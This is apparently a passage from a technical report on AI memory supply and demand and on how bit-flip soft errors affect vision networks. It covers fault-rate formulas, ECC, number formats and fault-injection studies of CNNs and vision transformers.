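HBM displaces ordinary memory because it uses more silicon for the same number of bits. The vertical connections that carry power and signals between the chips in a stack take up area on each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* gives SK Hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for the company's older DDR4, so HBM3 needs about 1.85 times the area per bit. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026)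 estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5. (Wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips.) Losses in stacking and testing probably explain much of the gap between these two ratios, since one bad chip can spoil a whole stack.

At that ratio, the 288 gigabytes of memory on one Rubin GPU use as much wafer area as 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for about 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

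AI demand is only one cause. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, also points to deliberate restraint by the large producers, which have put profit ahead of volume. New factories are also expensive and slow to build. CSIS estimates that one costs $15 to $20 billion and typically takes several years to become operational.

Forecasts of relief range from late 2027 to 2030:

- CSIS does not expect SK Hynix's new plants to ease the shortage until at least late 2027.
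- Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a Gartner study, expects no material rebalancing before 2028 and a tight DRAM market through 2030.
- Team Group's chief executive expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, Herbst reports.
- SK Hynix has said that the shortage will last until 2030.

Team Group and SK Hynix profit from high prices and have reason to encourage customers to sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Herbst also cites Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and notes that past memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, likewise points to the risk of overcapacity later.

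The memory shortage has raised the cost of small devices that run vision networks, but the growth of those networks did little to cause it. At the September price, memory for ViT-B/16's 87 megabytes of 8-bit weights costs about $2, up from about 40 cents a year earlier. But a device needs memory for much more than its vision network, and the price of eight gigabytes rose from about $35 to $192 over the same period. CSIS describes carmakers as among the buyers particularly affected, partly because they take a long time to approve a part from a new supplier.

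### Larger models and heavier use

Chip output and memory prices have both risen steeply, but that alone doesn't show that larger models caused the increases. Both would also rise steeply if models stayed the same size and people used them more.

Records of language-model use strongly support the second explanation. *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges* (Jing, 2026) reports that the number of tokens Google's AI handles each month grew from about 9.7 trillion to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years, a 330-fold increase. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use had recently been growing around tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year.

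The number of tokens produced can grow faster than chip capacity for a while if chips were partly idle, if companies move chips from training to inference, or if the average token takes less computation. If the average model had needed more operations per token, the gap between token growth and capacity growth would have been harder to close. This is fair evidence that use, rather than model size, drove most of the recent growth in demand for inference, but it isn't conclusive because Epoch AI does not know the average size of the models that produced those tokens.

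A token count also combines the number of users with the length of their requests, and length can matter as much as model size. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second the world's stock of two types of Blackwell GPU could generate with Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For longer requests, such as a software agent might send, with 128,000 tokens of input and the same output, it was 500 million, or one-fortieth as many.

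Memory demand also grows with the number and length of requests. All users on a machine share Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights, but each request needs its own cache to store the attention keys and values of the text so far. The cache takes about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request and about 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token request. Around 110 of the longer requests at once fill as much HBM as all the weights. A vision encoder needs no such cache because it processes a picture in one pass.

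Training also adds to demand, but for a widely used vision network it can take little computing compared with running the network. Training ViT-B/16 for 400 passes through ImageNet takes about as many operations as running it on 1.5 billion pictures. The vehicle's eight cameras would produce that many pictures in 74 days, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would produce them in under two hours. This count leaves out failed runs and experiments, which may take several times as much computing as the final run. Training one of the largest language models can occupy thousands of chips. Epoch AI gives the example of PaLM, a 2022 Google model trained on 6,144 chips.

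Model size still affects the demand for chips. If a billion cameras each sent 30 pictures a second to data centres, running ViT-B/16 on all the pictures at 224 pixels would take about 3.5 million H100s at 30% utilization. MobileNetV2 would need about 60,000, so the choice of network changes the demand for chips almost 60-fold for the same workload. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026.

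The amount people use neural networks changes as the networks change. Epoch AI points out that more efficient models lower the cost of a token but also create demand, because tasks that were too expensive become worthwhile. An efficient vision network could likewise make it affordable to analyse every frame from a camera instead of one frame a second. With a camera that records 30 frames a second, the extra frames would cancel a 30-fold saving per frame.

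### What chip sales leave out

Supply records show how much computing power companies buy. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the performance of the average chip sold rose by 36% a year, as in the long-run trend, the number of chips sold must have grown about 1.8-fold a year, so demand for chips rose even as they became faster.

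Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, mostly because there were more of them and partly because the average chip was more powerful.

The same source found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Buyers were evidently getting hardware suited to long language-model requests, which is further evidence that they wanted it for running language models.

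Epoch AI estimates these numbers from financial reports, company disclosures and other sources, because chip makers often do not publish exact sales. Sales figures also don't show whether buyers have installed the chips or how much they use them.

The larger gap is that sales records don't show what the chips are used for. A GPU may train a language model one week and label photographs the next. The records also can't be used to tell a large model with few users from a small one with many. Much vision work is missing altogether, since Epoch AI's hardware database mainly includes chips that have trained a notable model or that large cloud companies rent out to train such models. Most processors in phones, cameras and vehicles meet neither condition.

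Attributing demand to larger vision networks would require usage logs that list the operations each model performed and the number of images it processed. Google released a rare record of this kind, which showed that CNNs made up 5% of the first TPU's workload, but it covers only one company's chip in 2016.

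## Calculating how many faults to expect as models and fleets grow

Growth could add faults in three ways. A model with more weights stores more bits, a model with more operations occupies the chip for longer on each picture, and a larger fleet contains more chips that can fail.

### The expected number of harmful faults

expected harmful faults = raw fault rate per bit × bits in use × time × share of faults that alter the output

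The raw fault rate is how often a bit flips, whether or not it causes harm. The last term, the vulnerability factor, is the fraction of flips that change the output enough to count as harm, so a factor of 0.03 means 3 harmful flips in every 100. Each study has to decide what counts as harm.

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to each part of a chip separately and adds up the results. Its case study is Eyeriss, a research accelerator whose main buffer would hold 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits, on a modern process. At the paper's estimated raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, the buffer has about 125 flips per billion hours. With ConvNet, a five-layer network that sorts pictures into ten classes, 69.7% of injected flips changed the top label, so the buffer's harmful rate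 is 87 FIT. With AlexNet, only 0.16% did, which gives 0.2 FIT. The buffer and raw rate are the same in both cases, so the 400-fold difference comes entirely from the vulnerability factor.

Estimates of the raw rate also vary widely. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, 2021) cites a range equivalent to 0.1 to 1 FIT per million bits for one older type of on-chip memory. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues) assumes 600 FIT per megabyte, or about 75 per million bits. The highest figure is 750 times the lowest. The chip's generation explains some of the variation. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* found that one NVIDIA GPU's registers had roughly ten times the error rate of those in a later GPU with smaller transistors. An improvement of that size would cancel out a tenfold increase in the number of bits.

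Different experiments measure different terms. Fault injection measures only the vulnerability factor, because the experimenter decides how many bits to flip. A neutron beam test measures the product of the raw rate, the bits in use and the vulnerability factor, because the beam strikes the chip while a program runs. Failure logs from data centres include the faults that operators noticed from every cause, including defects and power problems that a raw rate for neutrons leaves out. Tests of safeguards usually measure how much they lower the vulnerability factor.

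Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also tested whether multiplying the terms predicts error rates accurately. They measured the fault rates of individual GPU parts in a beam, multiplied them by vulnerability factors from fault injection, and compared the results with beam measurements of whole programs. For most programs, the predicted rate of silent errors was within a factor of five of the measured rate. The predicted rate of crashes and other detected errors was too low by orders of magnitude, because many of these begin in schedulers and other circuits that fault injection cannot reach.

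### The weights of ViT-B/16

Suppose a device keeps ViT-B/16 in memory without ECC, with an illustrative raw fault rate of 1 FIT per million bits and a vulnerability factor of 3%. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) reports a vulnerability factor of about 3% for two smaller vision transformers with 32-bit weights.

At 32 bits per weight, the model holds 2.77 billion bits. They flip at a combined rate of 2,770 FIT, or one flip per device every 41 years. A million such devices would have about 66 flips a day, and two of those would do harm.

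The harmful rate for one device is 83 FIT, or one harmful flip in over a thousand years. Li, Hari and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT for the main processor chip in a self-driving car, from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. That limit does not cover separate memory chips, but it shows that even such a low rate can be too high for a safety-critical part.

Storing the weights in 8 bits cuts the number of flips to a quarter. Each device would then have one flip every 165 years, and the million devices together would have about 17 a day. If 3% of these flips still did harm, there would be one harmful flip every two days.

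The share of bit flips that are harmful depends on the number format. Bhaduri and colleagues traced about 96% of the failures to the highest bit of the exponent. An 8-bit whole number has no exponent, so a flip can move the weight by at most half of its range, which should lower the harmful share. But most of the bits in a 32-bit number only adjust its finer digits, where a flip rarely matters. An 8-bit number has few bits like that, which should raise the share. The share would have to reach 12% to cancel the benefit of storing fewer bits.

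*How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (Libano, Rech and colleagues, 2021) describes a neutron-beam test of a tiny digit-recognition CNN on an FPGA. Changing from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers cut the error rate by 72%, but the share of errors that changed the recognised digit rose from 7% to about 15%, so wrong digits became only about 40% less frequent. The 7% and 15% are shares of wrong outputs rather than of flipped bits, so they can't replace the 3% in the example.

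The same raw rate of 1 FIT per million bits shows how the number of flips grows with the number of weights:

| Network | Year | Weight bits at 32 bits each (billions) | Flip rate (FIT) | Average time between flips on one device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.95 | 1,950 | 58 years |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2019 | 15.4 | 15,400 | 7.4 years |
| ViT-B/16 | 2020 | 2.77 | 2,770 | 41 years |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 704 | 704,000 | 59 days |

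Operations per picture grew 730-fold from AlexNet to EfficientNet-L2, but the flip rate rises only eightfold. It would rise fourfold if EfficientNet-L2 used 16-bit weights.

### Failures per hour and failures per picture

The number of operations affects the expected number of faults through the time they take to run. If a chip is always busy, a network with twice the operations does not make it fail more often per hour, because neutrons strike the chip at the same rate whatever it is calculating. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point out that running a program for twice as long doubles both the errors and the hours, so the FIT rate stays the same. Running more operations in parallel raises the FIT rate, because more circuits are in use at once.

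The number of failures per picture, by contrast, doubles if each picture takes twice as long, because the chip processes half as many per hour. EfficientNet-L2 needs about five times as much chip time per picture on a 2020 GPU as AlexNet did on a GPU of its time. If the two chips were equally sensitive, the risk per picture from faults during the calculation would have grown about fivefold, far less than the operation count grew.

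The same effect appears within a single network. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in two small networks and found that faults were about a hundred times more likely to hit values in earlier layers than in the last layer. The earlier layers took longer to run, so their values stayed in the hardware longer.

Counting faults per picture can be misleading for stored weights, because a flipped weight stays in memory until the model is reloaded. The vehicle with eight cameras processes 240 pictures a second, or 864,000 an hour. At 83 FIT, it would have one harmful weight flip for every 10 trillion pictures. If the vehicle reloads the model every ten hours, each flip affects about 4.3 million pictures on average. Across a large fleet, about four pictures in every ten million would therefore pass through a network with a harmful flip.

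A faster chip may complete more runs between failures even if it fails more often. Libano and colleagues compared two versions of their digit-recognition network, one with a single calculating unit per layer and one with enough units to do all of a layer's operations at once. The parallel version used 130 times as many of the FPGA's resources and was 133 times as likely to have an error from a given dose of neutrons, which supports treating the fault rate as proportional to the hardware in use. It was also over 1,000 times faster, so it completed more than seven times as many runs between failures.

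That advantage exists only if there are enough pictures to keep the faster, parallel version busy. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would leave it idle almost all the time. The errors in this experiment came from lasting changes to the memory that sets the FPGA's wiring, and such changes can build up while the chip is idle. If both versions processed the same few pictures, the parallel one would probably fail more often, both per hour and per picture.

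### Many devices at once

Suppose a job needs n devices and stops if any one of them fails. If each device fails independently at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The chance that all n survive is that number raised to the nth power, or e^(−nλt), the same as for one device that fails n times as often.

With chips rated at 1,000 FIT, a day-long job has a 99.998% chance of finishing without a failure on one chip, 79% on 10,000 chips, and 9% on 100,000. In a fleet of separate cameras, the number of faults also grows in proportion to the fleet's size, so the manufacturer sees more incidents. But a failure in one camera does not stop the others, so each owner's risk stays the same.

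Neutron strikes fit the assumption of independence well, but other causes of failure don't. For example, a failed power supply or cooling pump can stop every chip that depends on it. The average number of chip failures still adds up the same way, but the failures come in groups, so the job stops less often than the formula predicts and loses more chips each time.

Some chips also have far more faults than others. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, studied double-bit memory errors on the Summit supercomputer, which has nearly 28,000 GPUs. They counted 295 errors on 112 GPUs. Errors distributed at random would have hit about 293 different GPUs. On GPUs with repeated errors, half of the repeat errors came less than 20 hours after the previous one. Oles and colleagues suggest that manufacturing differences made some GPUs more vulnerable,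 and also link the errors to large swings in power use.

This makes it risky to predict a large cluster's failures from a small test. A random sample of 100 Summit GPUs would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all of the 112. Defective processors cause the same problem. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) says that operators of very large data centres have reported defects that cause silent errors in about 1 in 1,000 CPUs. If accelerators had the same defect rate, a server with eight of them would have less than a 1% chance of containing a defective one, while a job on 10,000 accelerators would include about ten defective ones.

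### Error correction

The ViT-B/16 example assumed memory without ECC, which is plausible for a cheap camera but not for a data-centre GPU. ECC corrects single flips, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues treat the vulnerability factor of protected memory as roughly zero. They expected about 2% of upsets in a GPU's registers to flip more than one bit in a word. If the same share applied to the million devices, ECC would correct all but one or two of the 66 daily upsets. It would also detect any double flips among the rest, so a device could reload its model instead of continuing with a bad weight.

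Uncorrected memory errors may become more important. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a study from NVIDIA, reports that multi-bit errors are becoming relatively more common while GPU memories are growing. When uncorrected, multi-bit errors may also do slightly more harm than single-bit errors. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a small language model's average accuracy was 64.0% after one bit flipped in a weight and 61.9% after two flipped in the same weight.

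ECC also does not protect flip-flops and latches, the small storage cells that hold numbers during a calculation. The number of these cells depends on the chip's design, not on the size of the model, so adding weights to a model adds few silent faults by itself if ECC covers all the chip's larger memories. More operations and more chips do increase the expected number of silent faults, because more operations keep the unprotected cells in use for longer and more chips add more of these cells.

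### The harmful share in larger models

A larger model in unprotected memory is as safe as a smaller one only if the share of bit flips that harm it falls as fast as its number of bits rises. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) seems to offer evidence of such a fall in language models. After simulated attacks flipped 5,000 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had 4.8% accuracy, while one with 70 billion still had 58.4%.

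But the larger model has 47 times as many weights, so with the same number format and raw fault rate, it would collect 5,000 random flips in the time the smaller one collected about 107. Testing both models with the same number of flips therefore favours the larger one.

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) instead compares models at the same bit error rate, which gives larger models more bit flips. Some larger models began to degrade at lower rates than several smaller ones, though differences in design and in how well the models did the task before any flips may also have contributed. The two studies are consistent, since a large model can tolerate more flips in total but a smaller share of its bits.

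*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on their earlier work, lists the chance that a fault reaches the output of various vision CNNs. The chance ranges from about 0.1% to 1.6%, with no clear trend by size, but the experiments used different number formats and kinds of fault. Bhaduri and colleagues' comparison of two vision transformers is cleaner, although the two models classified different sets of pictures. The larger model had four times as many weights, and about the same share of flips were harmful, so at a given raw rate it would suffer about four times as many harmful flips.

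## Fault-injection experiments on convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers have to measure the share of harmful bit flips by experiment, because no formula predicts how a wrong number deep inside a network will affect its answer. In a typical trial, a program runs the network on a picture, records the answer, flips one bit, runs the network again and compares the two answers. It then restores the correct value and repeats the trial with another bit.

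### Where researchers put the faults

The easiest place to inject a fault is a stored weight. Flipping one of its bits simulates a fault in unprotected memory. Because a corrupted weight affects every later image, researchers usually run the faulty network on many images and record how far its accuracy falls.

A program can also imitate a fault in the arithmetic circuits by changing an activation, or the result of a single multiplication or addition, while the network is running. Ordinary software such as PyTorch can make both kinds of change, so these experiments run about as fast as the network itself, but they don't model the chip.

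Li, Hari and colleagues started much of this research with their 2017 study. They simulated the Eyeriss accelerator and flipped bits in its buffers and latches while it ran four CNNs in six number formats. They injected 3,000 random flips into each hardware component, one per run. In their 2025 retrospective, they recall that people had thought neural networks largely resilient to soft errors, and that the study showed a single fault could cause a safety violation.

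They counted a fault as harmful if it changed the top label. They also tried other definitions, such as a new top label from outside the original top five, or a shift of more than 20% in the network's confidence. For networks with 1,000 labels, the definitions gave almost the same results, because a fault that changed the answer at all usually changed it completely.

Tyagi and colleagues simulated a chip in more detail, down to its individual flip-flops. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the network in software, but it exposes two errors in software-only injection. Software injection corrupts every result that uses a flipped weight, whereas a flip-flop on a chip might hold a copy of the weight for only four multiplications, so a flip there spoils at most four results. Software injection also misses the circuits that control the order of work, where a fault usually crashes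 the accelerator. Overall, Tyagi and colleagues found much larger accuracy losses than the usual software tools estimate. Percentages from software injection are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for predicting how often a particular chip will fail.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

In the 2017 study, the number format mattered more than the choice of network. The most extreme comparison was between two 32-bit fixed-point formats, which store a number as a count of small, equal steps. One format had 21 bits for the whole-number part and the other had 5, so flipping the highest of these bits changed a value by about a million in the first format and by 16 in the second. The first format had 260 times the rate of harmful faults. (The retrospective's list of findings calls both formats floating-point, but its description of the experiment shows that they are fixed-point.)

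Floating-point formats have a similar weakness in the exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Exponent bits that encode the whole number E scale the value by 2^(E−127). A weight of 0.03125 is 2⁻⁵, so E is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits changes E to 250, or 11111010, and the weight becomes 2¹²³, about 1.1 × 10³⁷.

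The damage to the same weight is very different in other formats:

| Format | Weight before | Weight after flipping the top exponent bit, or the top bit of the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.03125 | 1.1 × 10³⁷ |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, eight of them exponent) | 0.03125 | 1.1 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit floating point with five exponent bits | 0.03125 | 2,048 |
| 8-bit whole number, in steps of 0.001 | 0.031 | −0.097 |

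Nearly all the weights of a trained network are between −2 and 2, and every 32-bit weight in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 can turn the weight into an enormous number. If flips in that bit always ruined the network and flips in the other 31 never did, one in 32 flips, or 3.1%, would be harmful.

For the same reason, bfloat16 offers no protection from these flips. It cuts each weight from 32 bits to 16 but keeps the dangerous bit, so the share of flips that are ruinous doubles from one in 32 to one in 16. At a given raw fault rate per bit, the number of ruinous flips stays the same.

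The effect of the 16-bit format with five exponent bits depends on the network. In the retrospective's table, switching from 32-bit numbers to this format reduced the harmful share from 1.62% to 0.28% in a CNN called NiN, but only from 0.38% to 0.32% in AlexNet. AlexNet has layers that scale down unusually large activations and NiN does not, so those layers may already have been reducing many of the large errors that the smaller exponent prevents.

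### 51,000 flips in two small vision transformers

Bhaduri and colleagues incidentally tested the one-in-32 pattern in detail by flipping single bits in the 32-bit weights of ViT-Tiny (5.5 million parameters) and ViT-Small (21.7 million). ViT-Tiny sorted satellite images into ten classes, and ViT-Small sorted everyday images into 100.

Testing every bit of ViT-Tiny would take 177 million trials, or 56 years at ten seconds each. They used a random sample instead and chose its size with a standard formula from opinion polling:

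number of trials ≈ t² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

In this formula, e is the acceptable margin of error, p is the expected share of failures and t is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With a margin of one percentage point and p set to one half, the most cautious guess, the formula gives about 16,600 trials. The size of the network hardly affects this number. The experiments, including later ones on particular layers and bits, took 80 hours and totalled about 51,000 injections.

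A bit flip counted as a failure if it clearly reduced accuracy over a set of test images. The failure rate was 2.93% for ViT-Tiny and 3.18% for ViT-Small, each with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. Of ViT-Tiny's 485 failures, 450 were total collapses, in which accuracy fell below 20% or the calculation produced infinities or invalid numbers. The other 35 were partial losses of accuracy.

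Separate trials on each bit position are consistent with the one-in-32 explanation. In ViT-Tiny, flipping the top exponent bit caused a failure 87.35% of the time. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, so it should contribute 2.73 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Flipping one of the other seven exponent bits caused a failure in 0.56% of trials, which should add 0.12 points. The sum, 2.85%, is well within the margin of error around the measured 2.93%, and the top exponent bit accounts for 96% of it. The same calculation for ViT-Small gives about 3.0%.

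Bhaduri and colleagues also report that the top bit caused 449 of the 457 failures (98%) in the bit-by-bit trials. That figure slightly overstates the bit's role, because they tested it far more often than the others.

The sampling method overrepresents small tensors (blocks of parameters), which affects the overall rate. For each trial, the program picked one of the network's tensors at random and then a number within it, whereas neutrons would hit tensors in proportion to their size. The standard version of ViT-Tiny has 152 tensors. Fifty belong to normalization layers, which rescale values between the larger layers, and another 50 hold biases. Together these 100 tensors contain 0.6% of the parameters but received about two thirds of the flips.

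The normalization layers may be unusually fragile. The last one, with only 384 parameters, failed in 11.1% of trials, compared with 1.8 to 4.3% for the transformer layers in the published ranking. Bhaduri and colleagues explain that each of its scaling numbers affects every patch and that no layer between it and the classifier can absorb the error. The 11.1% rate corresponds to more than three of the 32 bit positions, so flips outside the top exponent bit must also cause failures, possibly because some of the scaling numbers are 2 or more. The lower exponent bits of such numbers are mostly 0, and flipping a 0 to 1 there makes the number much larger.

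The effect on the overall estimate is probably modest. If the normalization tensors failed 4% of the time, the rest would have to fail 2.4% of the time to average 2.93%, and the rate for a randomly chosen bit of memory would be close to 2.4%.

Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, avoided this problem by spreading flips evenly over all the parameter bits. They tested ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny, which share a design but were trained differently, and also found that flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage. Average accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than six flips in about 182 million bits. If each flip had a 3% chance of making the network collapse, six flips would do so in about one trial in six, enough to lower the average clearly.

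### Transformers and ResNets with 8-bit numbers

A single bit flip in an 8-bit integer rarely ruins a network, so researchers usually have to inject many at once. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in the results of multiplications and additions in four vision transformers (ViT-B, Swin-T, DeepViT-S and CaiT-XXS-24) and two CNNs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). They measured accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images at bit error rates (BER) from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷, defining BER as the number of flips divided by the number of bits in all the model's operations.

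All six networks kept their accuracy at low bit error rates (BERs) and lost it quickly beyond some threshold. ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at a BER of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24 at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Accuracy fell more gradually in the transformers, while in both ResNets it dropped to zero soon after it began to fall.

These rates are easier to interpret as flips per picture. The table assumes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and two results per MAC, one from the multiplication and one from the addition. Its last two columns assume 8-bit and 32-bit results, since chips often keep running sums in a wider format than the weights.

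| Network | MACs per picture (billions) | BER at which accuracy starts to fall | Flips per picture, 8-bit results | Flips per picture, 32-bit results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 | 35 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 2.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 36 | 144 |
| Swin-T | 4.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 65 | 259 |

Measured in flips per picture, the transformers' advantage is larger than the threefold difference in BER. CaiT-XXS-24 withstood about four times as many flips as ResNet-18, and Swin-T seven or eight times as many. These ratios don't depend on the assumed number of bits, provided it is the same for all three networks.

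Even nine flips in one picture is far more than would occur in a working chip. The experiment shows how many faults a network can tolerate, and only indirectly how likely a single fault is to change an answer. Suppose that nine flips per picture lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by one percentage point, from roughly 70%. Each flip would then change a correct answer about 0.16% of the time, not far from the 0.25% that Li, Hari and colleagues' retrospective lists for ResNet-50 with 8-bit numbers.

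Xue and colleagues also protected one part of each network at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered. In the transformers, accuracy recovered most when they protected the feed-forward part, the two fully connected steps that process each vector separately. Protecting attention helped much less, which they attribute to softmax, because it keeps attention shares between 0 and 1 and so limits the size of an error.

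The number of operations must also explain part of the difference. In ViT-B at 224 pixels, the feed-forward steps do about 64% of the MACs in the transformer layers, so randomly placed flips hit them 1.8 times as often as they hit attention. A test that protects a whole part at once cannot distinguish how often faults hit that part from how much damage each fault does.

The position of a fault in the image mattered only in the CNNs. Errors in the middle of the image harmed the ResNets most, since ImageNet images usually have their subject there. In the transformers, the sensitive patches were scattered over the whole image.

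### Whether transformers tolerate faults better than CNNs

Bhaduri and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by Liao and Wang, *Analyzing and Enhancing the Reliability of Vision Transformer Models against Soft Errors*, that reached the opposite conclusion from Xue and colleagues. They say it found that vision transformers, including Swin, DeiT and ViT models, generally degrade faster than CNNs at the same BER. The citation is a single sentence and does not give the number format, the location of the faults or which bits the BER counts, any of which could change the ranking.

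Number format may matter most, because it limits how large an error can be. Suppose one patch's value is off by 0.1 and another patch gives it an average share of attention, one part in 197. The second patch then takes on an error of about 0.0005, which later layers can easily absorb. If the first value is off by 10³⁷, the second patch takes on an error of about 5 × 10³⁴, and so does every other patch. Attention therefore dilutes the limited errors of 8-bit numbers but spreads the huge errors possible with 32-bit numbers across the whole picture.

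*Global Clipper*, by Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, describes the same spreading in object detectors that use 32-bit numbers. A convolution passes an error only to nearby positions in the next layer, while attention can pass it to every position at once. In the transformer-based detector DINO-DETR, flipping one of the top nine bits of a number changed the detections or produced invalid numbers in 5.7 to 8.6% of runs. If flips in the other 23 bits were harmless, the rate for a random bit would be 1.6 to 2.4%, slightly lower than in the small ViTs.

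The location of the fault also changes what an experiment tests. Xue and colleagues corrupted single results, each of which feeds into one activation. A faulty weight in ViT-B corrupts one result for each of the 197 vectors, and in the early layers of a CNN it can corrupt thousands of results. Weight injection also never directly corrupts the products of queries and keys, because the network computes those from activations alone.

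The BER is a ratio, so the same value can mean very different numbers of flips, depending on the number of bits. A BER of 10⁻⁸ over ViT-Tiny's 32-bit weights amounts to about two flips. A BER of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the 8-bit operations of CaiT-XXS-24 is about a tenth as high, but it amounts to 36 flips per image.

At equal BER, a larger network also receives more bit flips. ViT-B/16 has 86.6 million weights and ResNet-18 has 11.7 million. If 3% of flips in 32-bit weights were enough to make either network collapse, each would have a 50% chance of collapse after about 23 flips. ViT-B/16 would receive that many at a BER of 8 × 10⁻⁹, and ResNet-18 at 6 × 10⁻⁸. ViT-B/16 would therefore seem over seven times as fragile, even though a single flip was equally dangerous in both.

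ViT-B/16 receives more bit flips than ResNet-50 whether the fault rate is set per weight or per operation, because it has 3.4 times as many weights and does 4.3 times as many MACs. The choice of rate matters more for a CNN with large fully connected layers, such as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 has only 1.4 times as many weights as AlexNet but does 25 times as many MACs.

Both findings could therefore be correct. Xue and colleagues give good evidence that these transformers tolerate small errors in 8-bit arithmetic better than ResNet-18 does. Liao and Wang's result would be expected if they flipped 32-bit weights and compared large transformers with smaller CNNs. An experiment that compared the designs themselves would need transformers and CNNs of similar size and accuracy, with the same number format and the same number of flips.

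### Model size and patch size

Comparing transformers with each other avoids some of these problems. In *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven ViTs with 8-bit weights. They flipped between one in 100 million and one in 100 of the weight bits, repeated each experiment ten times and recorded the bit error rate at which each model lost 1, 5 or 10 percentage points of accuracy.

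Larger models with smaller patches tended to withstand higher bit error rates (BERs), and thresholds could differ by several orders of magnitude between models. ViT-Large has about 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-Base, so it receives proportionally more flips at the same BER. If it can withstand an equal or higher BER, the average damage per flip must be at least about 3.5 times smaller. He, Liu and colleagues say the trends agree with the neutron-beam data in *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2024).

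The evidence on patch size is weaker. When He, Liu and colleagues injected faults into one layer at a time, ViT-Base lost more accuracy with 16-pixel patches than with 32-pixel patches (average scores of 5.4 and 4.3), the reverse of the trend for whole models. The two large models lost much less than either, but one of them had a different training recipe from the other models in the layer test, so size may not be the only cause.

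In *ALBERTA*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared DeiT-Base with DeiT-Tiny, which does 13.9 times fewer operations. They flipped bits in activations and kept only the flips that left a value within its normal range, assuming a simple check would catch the rest. This excludes the huge values that dominate the experiments with 32-bit weights. The remaining flips changed the answer 0.98% of the time in DeiT-Base and 2.49% of the time in DeiT-Tiny. In 22 of DeiT-Base's 50 layers, none of them changed an answer.

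The two percentages are uncertain because both probably give the first layer far too much weight. Liu, Singh and colleagues averaged the results across layers, weighting each layer by its share of the MACs. They report that the first layer, which turns patches into vectors, does about 100 times as many MACs as the layers inside the transformer blocks. A hand count for DeiT-Base gives 116 million MACs for the first layer and 465 million for a single feed-forward step. Their ratio would be about right if they had counted the inner layers for one token instead of all 197. The large number of layers where faults changed no answers is better evidence that DeiT-Base tolerates faults well, because it doesn't depend on the weighting.

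The paper also found that the original ViT was more fragile than DeiT-Base in every layer. The two networks have almost the same structure and size, so size is not the only influence on fragility. The paper attributes the difference to DeiT's training method, in which the network learns partly from another network's answers.

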